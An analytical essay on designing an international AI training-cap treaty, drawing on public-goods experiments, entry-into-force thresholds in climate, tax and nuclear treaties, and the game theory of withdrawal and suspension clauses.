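Treaties usually set one threshold for everyone, but each party could name its own. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, designed a system in which each person offers to contribute if at least *k* people do. By choosing *k* carefully, a person can avoid the risk of acting alone. In the ten-state example, a state gives up 4.5 by restraining itself, so if it pledges to do so only when at least five states do, it can never be worse off than if nobody acted.

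Reischmann and Oechssler prove that if players stick to such risk-free pledges and keep switching to ones that serve them better, every stable outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. A Pareto-efficient outcome can still include free-riding. If six of the ten states restrain themselves, the other four earn 6 each and would earn only 5.5 each if all ten did. The outcome is therefore Pareto efficient, even though full restraint would raise the total payoff from 33 to 55.

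A different approach is to negotiate one commitment that applies to everyone. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, compared this with two other approaches. *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, a follow-up paper, describes how four players with unequal payoffs bargained over a binding contract through a computer network. Some groups negotiated individual commitments, as countries did for the Paris Agreement, and others negotiated a complex common commitment like the Kyoto Protocol's. The groups that negotiated a single minimum contribution for everyone did substantially better than either.

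The ten-state example shows why a common commitment might help. A state loses 3.5 if it restrains itself alone but gains 5.5 if all ten do. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a single training cap for all parties. But that cap would restrain the leader more, because the state behind could catch up to the cap while the leader stood still.

### When nobody knows where the danger lies

In most of the games above, each extra contribution makes the group a little better off. AI policymakers also worry about a point beyond which disaster strikes. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) studied that problem with 400 students in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip paid each player €0.05, but unless the group bought enough chips, every player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed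 a group target and announced how much they would contribute, but neither was binding.

In one version, everyone knew that the group needed 150 chips to avoid a loss. If each player buys 15, for €6, the group just reaches that number. A player who buys none saves €6 but triggers the €15 loss and also loses €0.75 in benefits from the missing chips. The group needs every player's chips, so buying 15 is in a player's own interest as long as the others do the same.

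In another version, the number of chips needed to prevent disaster could be anywhere from 100 to 200, and was set by a spinning wheel after the players had bought their chips. Within that range, each extra chip reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the usual €0.05 added, a chip that costs €1 returns €0.20 to the buyer and €2 to the group as a whole. The players therefore face a prisoner's dilemma again, even though they would all be far better off if everyone bought every chip than if no one bought any.

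When groups knew the danger point, 18 of 20 avoided the loss, including all ten that did not know how large the loss would be. When the danger point was unknown, 16 of 20 groups bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The other four had at most a 20 per cent chance each, and they also suffered the loss. In the version where only the danger point was uncertain, groups promised about 158 chips on average and bought 77.

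Even when they knew the danger point, the groups had little margin for error. Two of the ten groups failed, each because one of its ten players bought far fewer chips than promised.

Negotiators of an AI treaty would be in the second situation, because nobody knows how capable a model must be before it becomes dangerous, and proposed caps on training computation vary widely. A government can assume that its next training run will probably not be the one that goes wrong, just as a player could assume that one more chip would probably not matter. Agreeing that a catastrophe would be terrible does not remove this temptation, since uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation in the experiment. Research that narrows down where the danger begins could help more.

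It might have to narrow the range a lot. With the payoffs in the 2012 game, a €1 chip repays its buyer only if the possible danger points span fewer than about 16 chips, instead of 100. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested the prediction that cooperation succeeds when this uncertainty is small and fails when it is large. They found that behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty around the dividing line. However, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews the experiments and reports that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain danger point than when they face none.

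Cooperation on AI could be even harder than in the game. The students' chips added up, so one player could make up for another's shortfall. But if the danger comes from the world's most capable model, extra caution in one country cannot offset a reckless training run in another.

Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that negotiators should not rely on fear of disaster alone. They suggest giving states a clear reason to join once others have, for example by restricting trade with countries that stay out. A participation threshold is similarly clearer than an unknown danger point, because each state can see exactly how many ratifications are still needed.

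### From students to states

The laboratory results support requiring full participation when every party matters and the parties are roughly equal. They are a less reliable guide to one-off bargains, such as an AI treaty between rival governments, because the players had twenty rounds and the advantage of being able to commit appeared only as groups gained experience. In the first round in Amsterdam, players who could commit gave 9.8 points on average, less than the 12.4 given by those who could not. By the last five rounds, groups in which all four players volunteered went ahead 94 per cent of the time.

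It is also unclear whether governments share the students' dislike of free-riders. Kosfeld and colleagues mention a Dutch advisory council that in 2006 advised its government against sticking too tightly to the Kyoto criteria, partly because large countries such as the United States had not ratified. This advice resembles the students' behaviour, but a government could make the same decision simply because it thought the treaty would not work without those countries.

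Cheating is a larger problem for AI agreements than in these games. In the Amsterdam and Hamburg experiments, an agreement took its members' points automatically, so nobody had to wonder whether the others were complying. Everyone also started each round with 20 points, so a free-rider who earned 44 points instead of 32 had no more power in the next round than anyone else. A state that breaks an AI agreement might gain a lead that makes later retaliation useless. The experiments probably overstate how well cooperation would hold up between states in an AI agreement.

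None of these games let a member leave an agreement or suspend its obligations after joining. In McEvoy's *Not It*, players opt out by declining to join. To test a suspension clause, experimenters would have to let members learn that someone had left or cheated and then decide whether to keep contributing. The second attempts in Hamburg come closest to such a test. Players there became less willing to cooperate after a failure, even though three of them could still have gained by going ahead.

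## How have treaties with entry-into-force thresholds fared?

In real treaties, a state that holds out can win trade concessions or keep the agreement from entering into force. Six cases cover the main kinds of participation threshold.

| Treaty | What entry into force requires | Time from adoption to entry into force | Can one state block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 11 ratifications covering two-thirds of world consumption in 1986 | 15 months | No |
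| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 55 parties, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 emissions | 7 years 2 months | Not at first, but Russia could after the United States refused |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 55 parties with 55% of world emissions | 11 months | No |
| Pillar One tax convention (text published 2023) | 30 ratifications and 600 of 999 points | Not in force | Yes, the United States |
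| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | Ratification by 44 listed states | Not in force | Yes, any of the 44 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 50 ratifications | 3 years 6 months | No |

### How Russia gained a veto over Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol set emission targets for industrialised countries, and its 55 per cent test counted only their carbon dioxide. According to the official table from UNFCCC, the United Nations climate secretariat, the United States produced 36.1 per cent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, Russia 17.4 per cent and Japan 8.5 per cent. No country could block the treaty alone when negotiators finished the text in December 1997, because that required a share above 45 per cent.

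That changed in March 2001, when President George W. Bush rejected the protocol. The other industrialised countries had 63.9 per cent between them, only 8.9 points more than they needed. Russia's share was nearly twice that margin, so it could now block the treaty. Japan's share was just below the margin. Under a weighted threshold, each refusal makes the remaining states more powerful. When Australia, with 2.1 per cent, also rejected the protocol, the margin shrank to 6.8 points, and Japan and Germany (7.4 per cent) could each have blocked the treaty too.

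Japan and the European Union ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002. *Russia agonizes over Kyoto Protocol*, an article from the period, reported that more than 120 countries had ratified the treaty but that it was still 11 percentage points short of the 55 per cent threshold. By September 2004, according to the UNFCCC, only Russia could close the gap.

Russia had already used its position to win extra credit for the carbon its forests absorb. After talks in Bonn in July 2001 set a limit on this credit, Russia asked for about twice as much. According to Frontline's *Tough targets, hard bargaining*, the next conference, in Marrakesh, accepted higher figures. A draft decision published by the UNFCCC let Russia count up to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year, equivalent to about 5 per cent of its 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Foreign Policy In Focus' *After Marrakesh*, a hostile commentary, argues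 that Japan, Canada, Australia and Russia knew they held a veto between them and used it to weaken the rules.

In a May 2004 trade deal, the European Union backed Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. The EU also dropped its demand that Russia raise domestic energy prices, according to Down To Earth's *Who's afraid of the Kyoto Protocol?*. DW's *EU Backs Russian Entry to WTO* quotes President Putin as saying that the EU had met Russia halfway and that Russia would now move faster towards ratifying the Kyoto Protocol. Russia ratified it that November, and it entered into force on 16 February 2005.

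Henry and Sundstrom (2007), in *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol*, argue that Putin kept other governments uncertain about whether Russia would ratify to collect such rewards. He also faced real disagreement at home, where his chief economic adviser maintained that the target would stifle growth. Most economists doubted this. Russia's target was its 1990 level, and its emissions had fallen by about 30 per cent by 2000, so it could comply without cutting emissions further and sell its spare allowances. Estimates of the possible income made in 2001 ranged from $4 billion to $35 billion a year, although the American refusal to ratify removed a major potential buyer.

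In the ten-state example, it made sense for the others to pay a state whose costs were unusually high. Russia's costs were near zero, but it could still demand concessions because the treaty could not enter into force without it. Some of those concessions also weakened the treaty, since each tonne of forest credit allowed an extra tonne of emissions.

A different threshold could have changed Kyoto's outcome. Without the United States, Australia and Russia, the other industrialised countries had 44.4 per cent of the emissions counted, so a threshold of 44 per cent would have let the treaty start without Russia. At 64 per cent, the United States could have stopped it alone in 2001. The negotiators chose a threshold between the two, so the United States could not block the treaty alone, but once it stayed out, Russia could.

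### Why Paris took only eleven months

The Paris Agreement also requires 55 parties and 55 per cent of emissions, but it counts the whole world's greenhouse gas emissions. The UNFCCC put China's share at 20.09 per cent, the United States' at 17.89 per cent, the European Union's at 12.08 per cent and Russia's at 7.53 per cent. No two parties could block entry into force. Even China and the United States would have needed a third large emitter, such as Russia, to keep the ratifying parties' share below 55 per cent.

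Governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015. By 21 September 2016, 60 parties had joined, which met the first condition (Bioenergy International, 2016). The European Union joined on 5 October, and WRI's *Paris Agreement Clears Final Hurdle to Begin New Era* put the new total at 74 parties with 58.82 per cent of emissions. The agreement entered into force on 4 November. Russia did not join until 2019, but this time it had no veto, so the other parties did not need to offer concessions for its ratification.

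Paris entered into force quickly partly because it required less. Each country sets its own emissions target, and the agreement has no penalty for missing it. Countries observe even the reporting duties loosely. Finke notes that only 57 of 194 parties had submitted their latest plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline. The American president could also join without a Senate vote, which had been an obstacle for Kyoto.

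The emissions table was a compromise. China's figure dated from 2005 and the US figure from 2013, and the UNFCCC warned that the table was not an accurate estimate of world emissions. But everyone could see in advance exactly how much each ratification would add, so nobody had to argue about it later. A threshold counted in computing power would need a similar table, and its figures would go out of date much faster.

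Meeting the threshold also did not ensure that the largest emitters would stay. The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026. UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* page lists 194 parties of a possible 198, and the agreement remains in force. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, it would stay in force even if the remaining parties' share of emissions fell below 55 per cent.

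### Trade restrictions on outsiders

The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, needed ratification by parties that accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. The United States and the European Community each accounted for somewhat less than a third, so neither could block the protocol alone. If either had refused, one more refusal by Japan or the Soviet Union, which each accounted for about a tenth, would have blocked it. Kyoto later had the same weakness, but both of the largest consumers ratified the Montreal Protocol. It entered into force on 1 January 1989, the earliest date its text allowed, with parties that accounted for more than 80 per cent of consumption.

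The protocol also gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade with non-parties. Article 4 required parties to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of entry into force. Later steps restricted exports of the chemicals to non-parties and imports from them of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. The parties could exempt a non-party that met the protocol's limits.

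Trade restrictions work better when many states have already joined, so a threshold helps. In the ten-state example, a state always loses 3.5 by joining. If each member's trade ban makes an outsider lose 0.5, five members can make it lose only 2.5, so the other states stay out. With eight members, an outsider loses 4, so the last two join. Nobody then wants to leave, because a state that left would lose 4.5 from the bans of the nine remaining members. A threshold of eight therefore keeps the treaty from taking effect until the group is large enough for its ban to work.

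The calculation assumes that members will stop trading with outsiders. Ending trade in a few industrial chemicals was easier than ending trade in a country's main exports would be.

The Montreal Protocol now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. It is the best precedent for Barrett and Dannenberg's advice to restrict trade with countries that stay out, though its trade measures were not the only reason it succeeded. Industry also found affordable substitutes, developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the parties set up a fund to help pay those countries' costs. China and India joined only after the fund was set up.

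### One state with nearly half the points

The United States can block the tax convention known as Pillar One on its own, which it could not do with Kyoto. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published the text in October 2023. The convention covers companies with annual revenue above €20 billion and profit margins above 10 per cent. It would let the countries where these companies' customers live tax a quarter of the profits above that margin.

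The drafters gave each country points according to how many of these companies are headquartered there. To enter into force, the convention needs 30 ratifications and 600 of the 999 points. The United States has 486 points, so all the other countries together have 513, which is 87 too few. Any group of states with at least 400 points can block the convention, and the United States is the only state that can do so alone.

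The practical reason was that, without the United States, the convention would lack the home country of nearly half the companies it was meant to tax. But ratifying it as a treaty would require the votes of two-thirds of the American Senate, so 34 senators could block a deal among well over a hundred countries. Governments missed their target of signing the convention by the middle of 2024, and in January 2025 President Trump declared that the OECD's global tax deal had no force in the United States without an act of Congress.

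Without the convention, France, Britain and several other countries can keep their direct taxes on the revenue of large digital companies, which parties to the convention would have to give up. The United States therefore loses something by refusing to join, though it can threaten tariffs to try to stop these taxes. How much a veto is worth depends on what the other states can do without a treaty. In AI, a government that refused to join a training cap might face rivals who kept racing, which would worry some governments much more than others.

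### A list of 44 states

Drafters who want to be sure that particular states join a treaty can require those states to ratify it before it takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, enters into force 180 days after 44 listed states have ratified it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, these states are the members of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, that had nuclear power or research reactors. This rule covered the states with nuclear weapons and those that might one day build them, without singling any of them out. It also let countries such as Peru and Bangladesh, which nobody expected to test a bomb, block the treaty's entry into force.

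A treaty that needs ratification by every state on a long list is likely to fail even if each state is fairly willing. If each of the 44 had an independent 95 per cent chance of ratifying, all of them would ratify only about 10 per cent of the time. Each would need a chance above 98 per cent for success to be more likely than failure. With a list of two, such as the United States and China, a 95 per cent chance each would mean success 90 per cent of the time. In reality, rivals watch each other, so one state's ratification or refusal could sway the rest.

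India objected before the treaty opened for signature. It had said it would not join, and it saw the list as an attempt to pressure it. India blocked the Conference on Disarmament from adopting the text, so supporters took the treaty to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996.

Support has since grown almost everywhere else. The treaty had 188 signatories and 179 ratifications in July 2026, according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026), from the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO. But nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The ninth is Russia, which ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023 to put itself on an equal footing with the United States.

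Russia could do this without notice because the treaty was not in force. If it had been, Article IX would have required Russia to give six months' notice and explain the "extraordinary events" that had jeopardised its supreme interests, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty CTBT* (2026). Russia could leave more easily because the other nuclear powers had not all ratified, and its departure made the threshold harder to reach.

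The 179 states that have ratified could lower the threshold and bring the treaty into force without the remaining states, but in thirty years they have not. Most of them have no nuclear weapons and had already promised not to acquire any, so a ban that bound only them would change little. This made their threat to let the treaty fail believable, but it did not persuade the remaining states to ratify, because they could tolerate that outcome.

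### Restraint without a treaty in force

Even so, nuclear testing has nearly stopped. Since the treaty opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, and North Korea's test in 2017 was the last. The treaty is only partly responsible, because the Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before negotiators finished the text.

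The CTBTO has also built most of the treaty's monitoring network. It has certified 307 of 337 planned facilities, which detect shock waves in the ground, sea and air and check for radioactive particles. Russia hosts 32 of them. Robert Floyd, the organisation's head, told Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* that Russia still runs these stations and sends their data to Vienna.

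On-site inspections are the main missing part. Until the treaty is in force, the organisation has no right to send inspectors to a site, even if a station records a suspicious tremor. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries practised an inspection in Namibia, with a simulated nuclear test and planted evidence.

Only national promises remain, and they depend on each other. Russia says it will not test as long as the United States refrains, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*. In 2025 Trump announced that the United States would resume testing and accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. Floyd warned in Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний* that one major power's return to testing could set off a "domino effect". The promises have no notice period and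 no procedure for settling an accusation like Trump's.

This arrangement is encouraging for AI in one respect, since it shows that rivals can hold back for decades before a treaty enters into force. But the large nuclear powers had already tested their weapons many times and could maintain them without new explosions, whereas an AI developer that stops training gives up improvements it has not yet made. A nuclear explosion is also much easier to detect than a training run inside an ordinary-looking data centre.

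### Fifty ratifications and no nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons avoided the test-ban treaty's problem by requiring ratification by any 50 states. Governments adopted it in July 2017. It took effect on 22 January 2021, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. It now has 75 parties, and another 26 states have signed it, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. None of the nine states known or believed to have nuclear weapons has signed or joined it, and all nine boycotted its first review conference, which ended in December 2026.

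The prohibition treaty is in force with 75 parties, while the test-ban treaty is not, despite 179 ratifications. The prohibition treaty has not removed any warheads, because its members had none. Its supporters hope to change opinion over time and to help people harmed by past tests. At the review conference, the parties agreed on a programme to match affected communities with offers of help. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, also saw the conference's influence in a new British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear test veterans and in a wider French compensation law.

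The choice of threshold depends on whether a treaty is useful without the states that matter most. A low threshold suits a treaty meant to build a norm or help victims, and the Council of Europe's AI convention requires only five ratifications. A training cap with a low threshold could restrain its members while the leading developers stayed outside and pulled further ahead.

A high threshold avoids that outcome but gives a veto to every state whose participation it makes necessary. That veto is easier to accept when the state could defeat the treaty's purpose anyway. The Kyoto and test-ban treaties also gave vetoes to other states. Kyoto gave one to Russia, although Russia's emissions target required no cuts, and the test-ban treaty's list of required states gave one to dozens of governments without nuclear weapons. An AI treaty could name the few states without which a cap would fail and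 require only a set number of ratifications from the rest. Each named state could still demand concessions for joining, but the others would at least get restraint they needed in return.

### Do high thresholds slow ratification?

The six treaties suggest that thresholds matter, but the statistical evidence is thin. *The Kyoto Protocol*, a quantitative study of bargaining and European integration, comes close to addressing the question. It found that domestic obstacles to ratification did not affect how countries bargained over the protocol, and that the outcome of the bargaining did not affect ratification. European countries ratified together and offered most other participants selective incentives, such as EU membership. This supports the view that side deals helped bring Kyoto into force, but the study does not measure what effect a different threshold would have had.

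Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) compares how fast states joined five treaties on weapons of mass destruction. The TPNW fell behind the other four about three and a half years after it opened for signature, shortly after it entered into force. Some governments may have felt less urgency once their ratification could no longer help bring the treaty into force, but it is at least as likely that the willing states had already joined. The test-ban treaty, which has by far the strictest threshold of the five, stayed ahead of the TPNW throughout the later years of the comparison.

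Selection effects make such comparisons hard to interpret. Drafters tend to set high thresholds when a treaty would be useless without certain states, and those treaties often ask the most of those states. Slow ratification may then result from the difficulty of the bargain, which also led drafters to set a high threshold. Nor did the prohibition treaty's low threshold cause the nuclear-armed states' absence. Those states also stayed away from the negotiations, so the drafters could not have required their ratification without giving up on entry into force.

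A study of only the treaties in force would underestimate how long treaties with high thresholds take to come into effect, because it would omit the test-ban treaty and Pillar One. Including them would reduce this bias, but nobody knows how long they will take. The study would still omit negotiations that collapsed because the parties could not agree on a threshold.

Kyoto and Paris offer the closest to a fair comparison, since they share a subject, many of the same governments and the same two numerical thresholds. Kyoto took almost eight times as long as Paris to enter into force. The treaties differed in how they calculated emissions, and American politics had changed, but the biggest difference was how much they demanded. A similar contrast is likely in AI, where governments might quickly meet a high threshold for an agreement to share safety research but take years to meet the same threshold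 for a binding cap on training.

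## Does a right to suspend obligations strengthen a commitment or invite defection?

A participation threshold governs how a treaty begins. The consequences of a member later cheating or leaving depend on the treaty's exit terms, which nearly every treaty has. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) found that 70 per cent of a sample of international agreements had a withdrawal clause and 19 per cent had an escape clause, which lets a government pause an obligation temporarily without leaving or breaching the treaty. Only about 6 per cent had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date.

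An escape clause is a kind of suspension clause that governments usually invoke because of trouble at home, such as a surge of imports that threatens an industry. In an AI treaty, the trigger would more likely be another state cheating or staying out of the treaty. Most research on flexible treaties concerns escape clauses in trade, so it is better evidence on whether states like having a way out than on whether threats to suspend make others comply.

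### Escaping at a price

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, modelled two countries that trade over many periods. In each period, domestic firms press their government to raise trade barriers, and neither government can predict how strong that pressure will be in future. A government can keep its barriers low, or raise them for one period and pay a penalty the two countries agreed in advance. It can also raise them without paying, but then cooperation ends for good.

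If the penalty for using an escape clause is very low, governments use it all the time and the agreement achieves little. If the penalty is too high, a government under severe pressure abandons the agreement altogether. With a moderate penalty, a government uses the clause in its worst periods, accepts the penalty and then returns to compliance. Rosendorff and Milner show that some penalty of this kind leaves both countries at least as well off as they would be without an escape clause.

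In the ten-state example, a state that stops restraining itself while the others continue gains 3.5 in an ordinary period. If it could escape for a fee of 2, it would pay every time and never restrain itself. If the fee were 9, shared equally among the other nine states, it would escape only when unusual pressure pushed its gain above 9. The others would lose nothing, since each would receive 1 unit to replace the benefit it had missed.

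A fee also discourages governments from suspending their obligations on a pretext. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, consider governments that know their own political pressures but not each other's. A government can exaggerate its troubles if escape is free, but it has no reason to invent a crisis if doing so costs 9 and gains 3.5.

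The trade record fits this account. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO), a country that used the main escape clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt or face retaliation. Rosendorff and Milner report that governments used the clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. Governments used antidumping duties, which are extra tariffs on imports sold at unfairly low prices, more than 2,000 times after 1970. These duties required no compensation, but they also required less proof of harm, so compensation was not the only difference between the two measures.

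A fee for suspending obligations probably wouldn't work for AI, because a state that exceeded the cap and then paid would still have the model. Rosendorff and Milner note that arms control agreements often allow withdrawal but seldom allow temporary escape, and suggest this is because leaders face fewer sudden domestic pressures over weapons than over trade. Another reason may be that a weapon developed during a suspension remains useful afterwards. AI is subject to commercial lobbying, as trade is, and offers lasting advantages, as weapons do, so governments would probably want an escape clause that would be unsafe to include in the treaty.

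### Do exit terms bring states in?

Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach. They cite James Fearon's 1998 finding that states bargain harder and longer when they expect an agreement to last, because they will have to live with its terms. A government has less reason to hold out for better terms if it can later escape a bad bargain.

Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, tested this idea on the world trade system. Countries need a domestic antidumping law to use the system's main form of flexibility, and only some have one. Simply comparing countries with and without these laws would mislead, because joining the WTO itself makes countries more likely to adopt them. Kucik and Reinhardt therefore used a statistical model that accounted for influence in both directions and for countries' choice of whether to join.

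After this correction, countries with antidumping laws were significantly more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs, and charged lower tariffs in practice. The tariff results are evidence from one case against critics' fear that flexible treaties attract members by requiring little of them.

Research by Bown and Crowley, described on VoxEU, suggests that some antidumping duties are the kind of temporary retreat one would expect in a self-enforcing trade agreement when imports rise. This finding may not carry over to AI. An antidumping duty affects particular products while the country keeps its other commitments, and removing the duty largely restores the old trade. A temporary retreat from a training cap would be much harder to reverse.

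Environmental treaties have a free-riding problem more like that of AI agreements, and the evidence from them favours stricter exit terms. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, studied 619 treaties and found that states were more likely to sign those that required longer notice of withdrawal. One explanation is that long notice reassures each state that the others cannot leave suddenly. But only about 2 per cent of the treaties required more than 12 months' notice, so the result rests on few cases. States also preferred notice periods like those in treaties they had already signed, which suggests that habit plays a part.

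Drafters seem to reason along the same lines. In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) examined 86 agreements and, as Peacock and colleagues report, found longer notice periods where members had more incentive to defect. By that logic, an AI treaty should require long notice. Finke suggests four months, which is shorter than the notice period in roughly 70 per cent of those agreements. He worries that a non-member could catch up while the members are still bound, and without that danger he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

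Members need enough notice to respond before a departing state can exploit its freedom from the agreement. But if the notice period is longer than an outsider needs to build a large data centre, members could fall behind while they wait to suspend their own obligations. A drafter could set a longer period for departures and a shorter one for responses to an outsider.

### What easy exit costs

Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, explains why an exit clause can help a treaty attract members but weaken it afterwards. More states may join, and they may promise more, if they can leave a bargain that turns out badly. But once they have ratified the treaty, the same clause lets them leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Even a state that wants to cooperate will invest less in an agreement that its partners may soon abandon.

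Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded in that time, or 3.5 per cent, had lost any member. So an exit clause does not usually lead many members to leave. Some withdrawals were also harmless, because states were replacing a treaty with a newer version.

But these figures leave out threats to withdraw, which can change a treaty without anyone leaving. The United States once gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention on air travel, obtained the changes to airline liability that it wanted, and then cancelled the notice. A leading AI power could do the same with a training cap, and its threat would be more effective because the other parties could not easily do without that country.

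Generous exit terms could also come with weak obligations. Suppose all ten states join a treaty that requires only half as much restraint, with half the costs and half the benefits. Each earns 2.75, for a total of 27.5, which is the same total as when five of them restrain themselves fully and the rest do nothing. A treaty that required less than half would therefore do worse than the small group, despite having twice as many members. Helfer cites a 1998 article by George Downs and colleagues, who argue that states can cooperate more deeply if committed members start alone and admit the less committed later.

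Koremenos is more optimistic, arguing that the details of exit clauses, such as notice periods and whether a state needs approval to escape, stop members from abusing them. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of the same book, adds that the typical agreement has an end date, which is hard to reconcile with the common view that states make promises credible by binding themselves. The popularity of flexible terms shows that governments value them, but not that a training cap with such terms would hold.

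### Would nine states stop because one left?

Whether a state leaves depends partly on what it expects the others to do. In the ten-state example, a state earns 5.5 as a member. If it leaves, it earns 9 if the others continue and nothing if they suspend the treaty, so it would stay if it firmly expected them to suspend. But as with a failed threshold, the nine remaining states earn 4.5 each by continuing and nothing by suspending, so their threat is not believable, even if the treaty clearly grants them the right to suspend.

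This changes if restraint is dangerous while a rival is unrestrained. A country that holds back its AI development might fall behind militarily or lose its best companies, and it could avoid that harm by resuming development. If *h* is the size of this harm, each of the nine remaining states earns 4.5 − *h* by continuing to comply while one state is outside. When *h* is 3, they still earn 1.5 and continue. When *h* is 5, they lose 0.5, so they suspend, and the state that left gets nothing.

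The threat is therefore believable whenever *h* is above 4.5, but then any single departure ends the agreement. Suppose each state has a 1 per cent chance of leaving in any year for reasons unconnected with the treaty, such as a change of government. The chance that all ten are still members after five years is only about 60 per cent. If only two of the ten are dangerous enough for their departure to end the agreement, it has a 90 per cent chance of lasting five years.

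A suspension clause does not create *h*. If the remaining states would rather continue, they can decline to use the clause, and a state considering leaving knows this. The clause matters most where *h* is high, because without it the remaining states would have to either continue a dangerous restraint or breach the agreement themselves.

### How long must a suspension last?

Studying how the prospect of future cooperation affects a state tempted to cheat requires more than one round, so suppose the ten states meet repeatedly and each values a payoff in the next period at 0.9 times the same payoff now. This discount factor is lower for governments that care less about the future or doubt that the agreement will last.

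A state that secretly stops restraining itself earns 9 instead of 5.5, a gain of 3.5. If the others find out after one period and all suspend their obligations for the next, the violator loses 5.5 then. With a discount factor of 0.9, that loss is equivalent to 0.9 × 5.5 = 4.95 when the state decides whether to cheat. This exceeds the gain of 3.5, so one period of suspension is enough to deter cheating.

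If the others take two periods to detect the violation, the violator gains 3.5 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 6.65. One period of suspension now starts later, so the violator loses only 4.46 from it. To outweigh the gain, the suspension has to last two periods, in which the violator loses 8.46.

| Periods before discovery | Gain from the breach | Shortest suspension that deters it | Cost of that suspension to the violator |
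|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 1 period | 4.95 |
| 2 | 6.65 | 2 periods | 8.46 |
| 5 | 14.33 | 6 periods | 15.22 |
| 8 | 19.93 | 18 periods | 20.12 |
| 9 | 21.44 | None | 21.31 if permanent |

The suspension needed to deter a breach grows slowly at first and then very fast as detection takes longer. A breach that stays hidden for nine periods leaves the violator better off even if the others never resume the treaty. Shortening the detection lag therefore deters breaches more than lengthening the suspension does. The calculation assumes that the others will eventually discover the breach. If they might never notice a one-period breach, one period of suspension deters it only when the chance of discovery is above 71 per cent.

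### The temptation to forgive

These figures also assume that the other states carry out the suspension. But once they have caught the violator, all ten states would do better to restart the treaty at once, since each earns 5.5 in a normal period and nothing in a suspended one. If a state expects the others to do this, the threat of suspension won't deter it from cheating.

Barrett's renegotiation-proof agreements have to give the innocent states no reason to cancel a punishment. One way is to make the violator restrain itself for a period while the others do not. In a treaty among five states, each member normally earns 0.5 per period. During the punishment, the four innocent states earn 1 each, so they prefer to carry it out. The violator loses 3.5 but accepts the loss because later periods in the agreement are worth 4.5.

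With six states, each member gets 1.5 in a normal period but still only 1 from punishing the violator, so they would all rather forgive. This form of punishment therefore works for at most five states, the same number that formed a stable group when the states met only once.

A treaty among ten states could do better by letting only some of its members suspend. Suppose four innocent states stop restraining themselves for one period while the violator and the other five continue. The four earn 6 each, more than their usual 5.5, so they would refuse to call the suspension off. The violator earns 1.5 instead of 5.5, a loss worth 3.6 after discounting. That slightly exceeds the 3.5 it gained from the breach, so the threat of suspension is just enough to deter it.

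The five innocent states that continue to comply also drop to 1.5 for that period. The treaty could rotate the right to suspend so that the same states did not always bear this loss. A more serious drawback for AI is that four developers racing for a period might cause the disaster that the treaty was meant to prevent.

Drafters could instead make suspension automatic and require every party's consent to lift it early. This would make forgiveness slower and less certain, but the parties would still have an incentive to forgive.

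### A lead that outlasts the suspension

The calculations so far assume that a violator gains only the extra payoff it receives while cheating. If a one-period breach also gives it a lead worth another 2 in every later period, that lead is worth 18 in total. The violator then gains 21.5 from the breach, and suspension has to last six periods to deter it.

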